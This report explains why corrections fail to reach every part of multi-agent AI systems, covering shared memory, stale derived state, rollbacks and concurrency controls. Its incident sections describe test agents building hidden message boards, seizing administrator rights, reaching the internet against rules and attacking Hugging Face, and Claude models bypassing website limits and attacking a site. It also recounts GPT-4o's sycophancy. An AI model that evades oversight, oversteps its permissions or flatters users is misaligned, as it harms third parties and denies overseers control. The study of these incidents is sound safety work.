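# Correcting AI systems with many copies, persistent memory and chains of agents

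## What it takes to correct an AI system with many parts

Correcting an AI system means trying to change what it believes, plans or does, including by ordering it to stop. This is rarely hard with a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because the user can point out a mistake and the next reply takes account of it. AI agents, by contrast, pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools such as web browsers, email accounts and payment services. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent working in a bank account or a clinic may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

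A company may now run many copies of one model, let them keep notes between conversations, and have them hand work to one another. A customer who wants to correct such a system still talks to one copy, in one conversation. Whether the rest of the system changes depends on how the company has connected its parts.

### The parts of an agent system

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, including commands to other software. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, store what it has learned and are the same in every copy. Telling the model in conversation that it is wrong does not change its weights. It changes only the context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and results from tools. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey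 of 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next, describes context as working memory that disappears when the call to the model ends.

A model on its own does not act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans the next step. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. Two instances of the same model with the same instructions can hold different information if one has had a conversation that the other has not.

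An agent's persistent memory is a set of records, stored outside the model's weights, that later sessions can read. A programming assistant may use it to keep a project's conventions for weeks. Memory that several instances read or write is a shared store, as is a common folder or message channel.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built an agent whose handling of memory is easy to follow. At each turn of a conversation, the agent retrieves relevant records from memory. The model then makes a claim about what the user needs, citing the records and earlier turns that support it. Next, it plans and makes tool calls, such as a hotel search, and writes the reply. Finally, it proposes adding, updating, deleting or merging records in memory. Errors can multiply at this last stage, because a faulty record has already influenced the claim, the search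 and the reply, and part of the result goes back into memory as a new entry.

Such entries are derived state, which is anything the system has stored that it produced from earlier records. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries, cached outputs (results saved for reuse), embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text in a search index), learned skills and executable procedures. When someone corrects or deletes a source record, the agent can still see and act on what was derived from it. In the works they surveyed, Ding and colleagues found much more on how to revise a record than on how to update what was derived from it, so a corrected fact can sit next to outdated versions of itself. Stale state is stored information that was once valid or accepted but is now outdated because of a correction or a newer fact.

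An agent may also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. In a pipeline, the output of one agent is the input of the next. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found both arrangements in commercial use. Coding products started worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and some customer-service systems passed queries from a routing agent to a specialist agent. Elsewhere, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, though agents working for different people in one organisation could affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code.

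### A travel assistant with someone else's budget

Suppose a travel company runs three instances of one assistant for the same customer, all reading and writing one shared memory. One instance chats with her on her phone, another answers her emails, and a third watches prices for a trip she is considering. To arrange the trip, a planner settles the dates and budget and passes them to a searcher. The searcher draws up a shortlist of hotels and passes it to a booking agent, which makes the reservation.

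The shared memory mistakenly gives this customer another traveller's hotel budget of 500 pounds a night, when her own limit is 120. Wang and colleagues call this a wrong-user record, one of four kinds of fault they planted in shopping, travel and customer-support agents. It is hard to detect because another person's preference looks like any other preference unless the customer's own history contradicts it.

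The customer sees an expensive suggestion in the chat and writes that her budget is 120 pounds. The chat instance replies with cheaper hotels, but by then the old figure may be in five places.

| Place | What it holds | How it can outlast the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The memory record | A hotel budget of 500 pounds a night | The chat instance answers from the conversation and leaves the record unedited |
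| A summary made from the record | "Spends about 3,000 pounds on hotels per trip" | The summary is a separate entry, and a search for the nightly figure does not find it |
| A cached shortlist | Hotels at 400 to 500 pounds | The searcher reuses saved results instead of searching again |
| The booking agent's plan | Reserve the top hotel on the shortlist tonight | The plan already names a hotel, so no step in it consults the memory |
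| The email instance's context | The record as it stood that morning | The email instance read the record before the correction, and nothing prompts a second reading |

ChatGPT users face a simpler version of this problem, with one person, one assistant and no booking agent waiting to act. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the same detail can be stored in a memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and a user who wants it gone has to clear it from all of them. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the detail less often but does not delete the source. Turning memory off keeps the old chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Even a complete deletion can take time to propagate.

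### Willingness and reach

An AI system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction or shutdown from people with the authority to order it, and not to obstruct them. The term comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). *Corrigibility* says that a corrigible agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. The paper also sets out formal conditions, one of which extends to any new agents that the agent creates.

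They worried that an agent might resist correction. An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone changes the goal or switches the agent off, so it has a reason to prevent either. Nayebi (2026) still uses their definition, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) broadens it to cover an agent that helps keep its developers or users informed and in control. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the intended character of the company's Claude models, similarly asks Claude not to undermine people who legitimately act as a check on it. Anthropic distinguishes this from blind obedience.

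All of this concerns whether agents are willing to accept correction. The customer in the example has a different problem, which is that her correction had too little reach. A correction's reach is the set of instances, stores and running tasks whose behaviour it changes. The chat instance accepted her correction at once, and the email instance would have done the same had it received the message. No agent argued or hid anything, yet she may still receive a confirmation for a room at 480 pounds. An examiner who tested each agent's response to correction separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

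Soares and colleagues had little reason to discuss how far a correction reaches. They wrote that the systems of their day were correctable in the sense that a programmer who found a bug could stop the system and modify it at will. This assumes that there is one system to stop and that the programmer knows where to modify it. With three instances, a shared memory and a half-finished booking, finding everything that needs to be stopped or changed is a large part of the work.

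A cooperative agent can help by reporting which subagents it started, what it told them and which records it wrote. The broader definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* seems to call for such reports. But an agent can report only what it or the surrounding software has tracked. If nothing links the shortlist to the budget record, even a cooperative searcher cannot tell the customer that her correction affects the shortlist. Providing that link requires provenance, which is a record of the inputs that went into each stored item or step.

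Where an error starts also affects how far a correction must go. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes errors in a system's beliefs, its objective and its behaviour. The wrong budget is an error of belief, and it affects every part of the system that has read the record or used something derived from it. Errors can also start in the weights or the shared instructions. Reid and colleagues point out that when many instances run from one specification, a single flaw appears identically in all of them. Such a flaw may do more damage, but the people in charge know where to look for it. The wrong budget is harder to trace because it spreads irregularly, depending on who asked what and when.

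### Four tests of a correction

Whether a correction has worked is really four questions, and a system can do well on one while failing another. Wang and colleagues measure the answer to the user's request separately from three levels of repair to what the system has stored. Applied to the travel assistant, their distinctions give these tests:

1. The present answer is right. The chat instance now proposes hotels within 120 pounds.
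2. The faulty source is gone. No active record gives this customer a budget of 500 pounds.
3. What came from the source is gone. The summary, the shortlist and the booking plan no longer depend on the old figure.
4. The error does not return. When the customer uses the system again, it works from 120 pounds.

In one of the same study's travel cases, a user asks which airline operates a confirmed flight. The airline is ANA, but a record from the wrong user lists Qantas, and that mistake has carried over into a summary of the flight. One of the repair methods compared had a language model review the failed run and decide what to delete and redo. The model removed the false record and produced the right answer, but it missed the summary, so the error came back.

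Removing the source of an error can also leave the agent's current answer wrong. In one shopping case, a false record listed a store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so a rival's price of $66.95 looked like the best offer. Deleting the record did not correct the recommendation, because the agent still relied on a price comparison that used the false price. Only a repair that reran the comparison corrected it.

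Derived state can be harder to correct than a leftover copy because it may have lost the information a correction needs. In the *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) experiments, researchers led a model into an error on a task with a known answer, let it build on the error for several turns, and compressed the exchange into a short memory. They then told the model what was wrong without giving it the right answer. If the memory had kept the wrong conclusion but dropped its source, the model confidently repeated the old value, and stronger models did no better. The same correction succeeded when the memory had kept the source. The summary in the travel example, "about 3,000 pounds per trip", has the same defect because it omits the nightly rate and the number of nights. If the customer writes only that the 500-pound budget is not hers, the assistant has nothing to recalculate from. It has more to work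 with if she states the correct figure, as she did.

Recurrence is the return of an error after it has been corrected. Wang and colleagues test for it by starting a fresh copy of the agent, loading only the records that are still active after the repair, and repeating the user's last request. They count the error as having recurred if the false fact reappears in the answer or an expected fact is missing. This happened in more than a quarter of the cases that their own method had at first corrected. An error can also return during a task. In *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory of which room it was in became correct after one update and wrong again later.

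The fresh-copy procedure suits one agent with one store. In the travel assistant, it would miss the email instance, whose context still holds the morning's version of the record, and the booking agent, which is halfway through its plan, because both are already running. For a system like this, "used again" has to include every running instance and every unfinished task.

None of the four tests covers what the system has already done in the world. If the booking agent reserved the 480-pound room an hour before the customer wrote, even a perfect repair of the memory does not cancel the reservation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method restores the agent's records but cannot undo irreversible outside effects.

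The customer can judge the present answer herself. The other tests require access to the stores, some record of where the stored information came from, and a way to run the system again, all of which the company controls. Research has so far given companies limited help with this. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offer a mechanism for rolling it back.

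## Correcting copies that run in parallel

The customer with the wrong hotel budget could correct the instance she was writing to and, if she found the right settings page, her own stored memories. The company behind the assistant can also change the instructions that all instances receive, the tools and networks they work with, or the model itself. Corrections at these levels differ in which copies they reach, how quickly they reach them, and what they leave unchanged.

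### Five levels of correction

| Level | Copies it reaches | How fast | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance's context | That instance, until its session ends | At its next output | Every other instance, the stored memory and all later sessions |
| One user's memory | Instances that read this user's records afterwards | At the next reading | Other users, and instances that have already loaded the old record |
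| System prompt or configuration | Every instance that receives the new version | As soon as the company puts it into service | Users' memories, earlier replies in open conversations, the weights |
| Tools and environment | Every instance that works through the changed tool or network, whatever its model | At the next attempt to use it | What the model is disposed to do, and other routes to the same result |
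| Weights | Every instance that runs the new version | About a day for a rollback of ChatGPT's model, longer if the company must train a fix | Memories, open conversations and other versions of the model still in use |

A company can quickly change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, because it edits one text and doesn't have to change the model. A conversation already under way follows the new instructions from the next reply if the software rebuilds the context for each reply. But old instructions that an agent has copied into a plan or passed to a subagent may stay in use. Correcting a user's memory can likewise leave old copies in use, and a shared memory may also deliver the new version late.

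A change to the tools or the environment works even if the model is still inclined to make the mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company added to its internal tests. If the classifier detects a model trying to break out of its testing environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This applies to every copy whose actions pass through the classifier. It doesn't reduce the model's tendency to try, or stop attempts that the classifier fails to recognise.

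### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI used two of these levels in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timing. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's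 *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The rollback was a blunt correction because it removed every change in the April update, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but OpenAI thought that each might have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

Neither account mentions what happened to the memories ChatGPT saved during those days, or to conversations users still had open. OpenAI says only that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Replacing the weights does not by itself change saved memories or old chats. A user whose business plan ChatGPT had praised on Saturday could return to the same chat on Wednesday, and the restored model would have that praise in its context. OpenAI gives no figures on whether this affected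 later replies.

### Correcting one instance out of 200

Suppose a company runs 200 instances of an agent that processes invoices, and all of them mishandle invoices in a foreign currency. A clerk notices the error in one instance and corrects it in that instance's context. On any given day, each of the other 199 has a 2% chance of receiving a foreign-currency invoice. When one does, it mishandles the invoice.

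The expected number of errors is 199 × 0.02 = 3.98, or about four a day. If the instances receive foreign invoices independently of one another, the chance of a day without an error is 0.98^199, or about 1.8%, so there is a 98% chance of at least one error on the day after the correction.

The clerk could go on correcting each instance after its first mistake. The number of uncorrected instances would then fall by about 2% a day, so correcting half of them would take 34 days, and each instance would make one error before it was corrected. This works only if the instances keep their contexts. If they start afresh every morning, they lose their corrections overnight and errors continue at the original rate.

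Foreign invoices may well not arrive independently, since a supplier abroad might send a batch to every department at once. Suppose this happens on one day in ten, that each instance then has a 0.2 chance of meeting a foreign invoice, and that none arrive on other days. Each instance's average daily chance is still 0.02. The expected total is still 3.98 a day, because it is the sum of the individual chances whether or not the instances go wrong together. Correlation changes how the errors are spread over time.

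| How the cases arrive | Expected errors a day | Chance of any error on a given day | Average errors on a day that has any | Chance of a week with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3.98 | 98% | 4 | Practically zero |
| In batches, on one day in ten | 3.98 | 10% | 40 | 48% |
| At all 199 instances together, on one day in fifty | 3.98 | 2% | 199 | 87% |

The last column helps in judging whether a correction worked. If the cases arrive independently, a week without errors is strong evidence that the correction has reached the other instances. If they arrive in batches, a week without errors is about as likely as not, even if 199 of the 200 instances remain uncorrected. The company would learn more by deliberately giving several instances a foreign invoice.

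### How alike the copies are

In the invoice example, all instances share the same fault, and the bunching has an outside cause. Copies of one model can also bunch because they respond to a situation in the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments from August 2026 in which this happened. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work at the same time on a text-based fantasy game. Programmers who work on shared code usually make their changes on a separate branch, which they can name as they like. Eighteen of the 30 agents created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

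Communication did not necessarily make the agents' choices more varied. Anthropic asked another group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

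These examples come from test settings, and picking the same branch name is not in itself a mistake. The result of 18 out of 30 also does not measure how often copies will share an error in other work. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to differ more, because they will have different histories and will not all use the same model. But copies have repeated a harmful action in real cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate test runs. An outside partner had built the tests, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The runs shared this false instruction as well as a model, so correcting the test setup would have applied to all four.

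### Can one corrected agent persuade the rest?

If the copies can communicate, the corrected one might pass the correction on. Anthropic did not test this, but it did test groups in which a single member may know something decisive. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted for one. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option. Individual agents also knew facts that no one else in the group did, and these should have settled the choice in favour of the right option.

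Each model was tested in 400 episodes. With Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority of the group chose the right option in about 85% of them. For the other models, the figure was between 17% and 36%, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from failing to pool the facts. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, whose members either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once the others agree.

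An agent whose user has just corrected it is in a comparable position. It holds a fact that the other copies lack, and the others agree with each other. The experiment suggests that letting them talk may not be enough to spread the correction, at least with most of the models tested. It does not prove that a corrected agent would fail, because no person had corrected any member of these groups. The other copies might find "the customer has confirmed that her limit is 120 pounds" more persuasive than one more consideration in a discussion. The results for Mythos 5 also show that the outcome depends heavily on the model.

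Making agents easier to persuade would also let false corrections spread as easily as true ones. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar by comparing them. As the rate of lying increased across tests, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Besides being willing to listen, an agent needs some way to tell whether a colleague has new information or is wrong.

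A company can avoid the problem by sending the correction to every copy itself. The ease of doing this is the main argument for seeing identical copies as an advantage. A firm with 200 human clerks would have to explain the rule about foreign invoices to each clerk and check that they had all understood. With 200 instances of one model, it can add the rule to the shared system prompt, test it on a sample and expect the others to behave in much the same way. One change can therefore correct an error that the copies share, and the four errors a day could fall to almost none by the next morning.

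The argument holds for faults in what the copies share. It is weaker for errors in their separate contexts and memories, such as the wrong hotel budget. A single update can also spread a mistake as efficiently as it removes one. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o mostly looked good in tests, then reached ChatGPT's users in two days.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days earlier, OpenAI had cleared and repaired the service that the agents then used to coordinate. OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for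 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and should have had no contact with the others. But they all got software packages from the same internal service, a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. From May onwards, agents in training had been leaving notes for each other there, which turned the service into a shared store that nobody had planned.

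Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the package service, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic took the service down. The next day, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, took it offline and revoked their credentials.

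OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online on 6 July. It removed a shared credential from new research tasks, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch had erased every message on the old board. It also reported the vulnerability to the product's developer. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

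OpenAI had treated the episode as a break-in to the package service and closed the route agents had used to obtain administrator rights. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The rebuild seems to have deleted the messages as a side effect. The repair appeared to hold at first, as three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new service failed.

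The agents still shared one package service, and many still had tasks that they could not complete by the permitted means. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI dates the first entry on a new message board to 16:01 that afternoon, less than three days after the rebuilt service came online. Wijk and colleagues date the first actual message on what became the main board to about 23:00. Both may refer to the same agent's activity, because the agent that sent the 23:00 message had been experimenting with the method for seven hours.

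Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The messages also give some evidence on whether one agent's objection can restrain others. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. Wijk and colleagues found that this was unusual. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their concerns rarely changed what they did. One declined to take part, and the attack continued without it. These objections came from the agents themselves and not from a person correcting them, so they are only indirect evidence about how a correction would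 spread.

### Carried over or discovered again?

The board may have returned because the earlier agents' behaviour influenced the later ones through the model's weights, which survived the clean-up. OpenAI says the rebuild erased the old messages, but it had trained the agents that built the new board while the old one existed. In its training records, it found rare cases in which agents had learned to use improvised channels and training had then reinforced the habit. It thinks this probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

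The other explanation is that similar agents facing the same obstacle found the same solution independently. Wijk and colleagues have good evidence that this happened within the July tests. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had begun a different one about five hours earlier. In its reasoning, it noticed that other agents used the same service, then worked out that it could ask them for help. Agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes twice, about five hours apart, with no sign that the second inventor had seen the first attempt.

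With so many agents, rediscovery was likely even if each had only a small chance of it. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000, each with a one in 5,000 chance of independently starting a message board. That gives four expected discoveries and a 98% chance of at least one, the same figures as in the invoice example. But one discovery was enough here because the other agents could find the board and join, whereas an invoice error stays with the instance that makes it.

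The evidence best fits the explanation that agents rediscovered the message board on 8 July and that their training had made this more likely. How much the training contributed is unknown. Testing whether a version of the model from before May also built a board in the same environment could help show this. OpenAI reports no such test, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. On either explanation, deleting the messages could not have prevented the board's return.

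A later relapse had a different cause, which was material that earlier agents had left in the package service. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found this material and used it to regain administrator rights without repeating the earlier agents' work. According to OpenAI, these agents ran on a different internal model from the one used in the attack on Hugging Face. A thorough clean-up of the package service would have helped here, but it would have done little to stop agents from rediscovering the same methods on their own.

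### Broader corrections at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's response to an alert on 19 July went well beyond the package service. It began stopping the active ExploitGym runs that day and had blocked new ones by 20 July. Staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing network access from these research environments and removed the package service from them.

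OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had also shut down all work involving the family of internal models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack, along with models derived from it. Yet on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use. Even a correction to the weights can miss some versions if the company does not know where all of them are running.

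OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It is also building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which is relevant to the separate problem of stopping agents that are already running. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it made this estimate already knowing how the incident unfolded.

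In October 2026, Anthropic made a broad correction to the environment by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company had found that, during tests and internal use, Claude models were working around restrictions on real websites and submitting forms there that they should not have sent. The suspension will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*.

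In early July, OpenAI fixed the specific weaknesses it had found and resumed testing within two days, but an agent that looked for another way out could still find one. Anthropic's suspension covers evaluations in which nobody has yet noticed a problem, and it applies to every copy of every model tested in them, including copies that would find a new workaround on their own. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because its measures of 20 July were also broad, and because by October Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's incident and from more serious cases of its own, which it had reported in July and September.

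Cutting off internet access does not change what the models are inclined to do. Anthropic is therefore also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions, Asianet Newsable reports. It has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. The suspension also limits what testing can find, because customers use Claude on the live web and offline tests can miss mistakes that it would make only there.

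## Shared memory, cached results and plans that keep the old version

Even if all three instances of the travel assistant read the same memory record, correcting that record once is not enough. An instance that has already read the record, like the one answering emails, keeps working from its old copy and may act on it much later.

### One correction, second by second

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June from shared memory and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to change the date to 21 June. The flight agent still books 14 June, so the traveller has a ticket for the wrong week even though every component worked as designed.

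Part of the delay comes from the memory itself. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this delay in MemClaw, a commercial service that lets groups of agents share a memory. Writing a record took a median of 1.8 seconds. Another agent's search then took a median of 0.83 seconds to return the new record, about as long as any other search. If the new record contradicted an older one, the service marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. The table applies these figures to Khan's example and assumes that the flight agent needs 12 seconds for its draft.

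| Time | Event | What an agent searching the memory now would find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The flight agent reads the date and starts drafting | 14 June |
| 2 s | The traveller's change reaches the memory service | 14 June |
| 3.8 s | The service confirms the change | Both dates, because the old record is still active |
| About 10 s | The service marks the old record as outdated | 21 June |
| 12 s | The flight agent books 14 June | 21 June |

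The traveller could see a confirmation eight seconds before the wrong booking. The flight agent had read the date before the change and nothing prompted it to check again, so a faster memory would not have prevented the mistake. A model can take minutes over one step, so the agent's working time often matters more than the memory's speed.

Khan calls this stale generation. It happens when one agent reads an item at time r and commits its result at time w, and a different agent writes a new value to the same item at time t, with r < t < w. In the table, r, t and w are 0, 3.8 and 12 seconds.

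### Consistency, versions and invalidation

Computer scientists dealt with outdated copies long before there were AI agents. A consistency model is a rule about when and in what order one participant's writes become visible to the others. Under a strong model, any read that starts after a write has finished returns the new value. Under eventual consistency, some readers may get the old value for a while, but all copies eventually agree once updates stop.

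Versioning gives a value a new version number each time it changes. A program can submit its result with the number of the version it used, and the store can reject the result if that version is out of date. With invalidation, the system tracks which components hold a copy and signals them to discard it when the original changes. Computer processors use invalidation for their caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of data.

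Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) propose applying these ideas to agents in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*. They expect this to be harder than in hardware because agents store information as ordinary language, seldom state what they relied on, and can contradict each other in meaning even when the data doesn't conflict. The paper is a position paper with no implementation or experiment.

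Common frameworks for building agents offer little protection against conflicting changes to shared data. According to *S-Bus* (2026), LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI have no rules on which agent owns a shared item and may change it, so conflicts are discovered afterwards, if at all. Ding and colleagues warn that writes from several agents can then combine into a state that none of them intended. A correction can also be lost if another update replaces it, and Khan reproduced a fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

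All three techniques work well for the store but less well for text that a model has already read. The software around a model can replace an outdated passage in the context before the model's next step, much as a processor refreshes its cache. But the model may already have written "the morning flight on the 14th is cheapest", and nothing links that sentence to the date record. If the software adds the new date without removing the old one, the model has to work out which is current.

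### Checking again before acting

Stale generation can occur even when every read returns the latest value. Khan found such a case using a program that searches through every possible sequence of steps in a small model of the system, with only two agents and one stored item. The flight agent is another example, since 14 June was the right date when it looked. The software must therefore also make sure that what an agent read has not changed by the time the agent commits its result.

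Locking does this by reserving an item from when an agent reads it until the agent has finished. In Khan's tests with scripted agents, the software silently dropped any operation that needed a reserved item, which removed 41% of all operations. This is dangerous for corrections, because the software would drop the traveller's change to the date while the flight agent had it reserved.

Snapshot isolation lets all agents read and write freely but compares versions before accepting a result. If the date has changed, the software discards the flight agent's draft, and the agent can start again from 21 June. Khan compared locking and snapshot isolation in a workflow where one agent writes a support ticket, a second sets its priority and a third resolves it. Stale generation occurred in 33 of 100 sessions without protection, in none with locking and in 3 with snapshot isolation. In those three,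 the second agent read an early version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing anything to the store, so the software had nothing to check. A stricter form of snapshot isolation also checks such cases.

In the most direct comparison, snapshot isolation increased the amount of text the models processed by about 8% on one workload. The models repeat roughly one draft for each one the software discards, so the extra processing grows with the share of drafts discarded. Locking made the ticket workflow about 1.6 times as expensive with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as expensive with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

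How often stale generation happens depends heavily on how agents share information. Khan built six scenarios from patterns in public templates for agent software. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario where agents revised a common workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. These results suggest that a company should look first at the items several agents keep updating, though the rates are not estimates for commercial systems.

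Khan's work also includes formal proofs, with 274 separate conditions that a program verified. They cover a series of increasingly strict guarantees:

| Level | What it additionally rules out |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing |
| L1 | Stale generation |
| L2 | A surviving result that depends on a step the system has undone |
| L3 | Outside effects that happen in a different order from the one intended |
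| L4 | A call to a tool that someone removed while the agent was planning to use it |

Khan tried the first three levels on sessions with real models. L3 and L4 have verified code but so far only artificial tests. The main proofs assume a single, unreplicated store, and they do not cover whether the new value would have changed an agent's decision. Khan measured this separately, and how often it did ranged from never, for an agent whose work did not depend on the value, to always, for one whose job was to assess it. No level lets the system take back an email or a payment.

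### Corrections that look like duplicates

A memory store can also reject a correction. Margalit and colleagues sent the memory store MemClaw 200 pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different regions for the same computer service. In all 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both statements, it marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of the 400 statements as near-duplicates before checking them for contradictions.

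"Her hotel budget is 500 pounds a night" and "Her hotel budget is 120 pounds a night" differ only in one number, so a filter that compares wording may treat the second statement, a correction, as a repetition of the first and keep the wrong figure. The rejection rate in the experiment shows that the order of the checks matters, and a store should look for contradictions before it discards duplicates. The rate does not measure how often real corrections are lost this way, because the test generator produced many exact copies and the service rejected first and second statements about equally often.

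The service also checked only attributes that it treated as having a single value. An earlier version of the experiment used "deployment region", which was not on that list, so the service skipped the check without reporting it. A customer may have several favourite cities but only one current budget, so the company has to tell the store which kind each attribute is.

### What gets into shared memory

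Many systems screen claims for quality before other agents can read them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Teams of six agents received documents, some of them false, and proposed claims for a shared memory over six rounds. Another agent then answered questions using only that memory. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

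When the memory contained a false claim and no true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time, whichever model it used. In 160 cases where the memory held one true claim and one false claim, the agent gave only the false value in 15% and both values in another 46 cases. When there were three or more false claims and one true claim, it gave only the false value in 42% of cases. Adding a correction without removing the old record therefore helps, but less so if the error has already produced several entries. The researchers could measure this in only one kind of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the true claim.

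Agreement is a poor test of whether a claim is true if agents or documents copy each other. The study's majority rule admitted a claim if at least one cited source supported it and nothing visible contradicted it. With Qwen, this rule admitted every false claim. A stricter rule counted near-identical sources as one and required two independent sources. It stopped word-for-word copies, but when a copy was reworded, the answering agent adopted the false claim in about two thirds of cases. It also admitted only 5% to 13% of the true claims.

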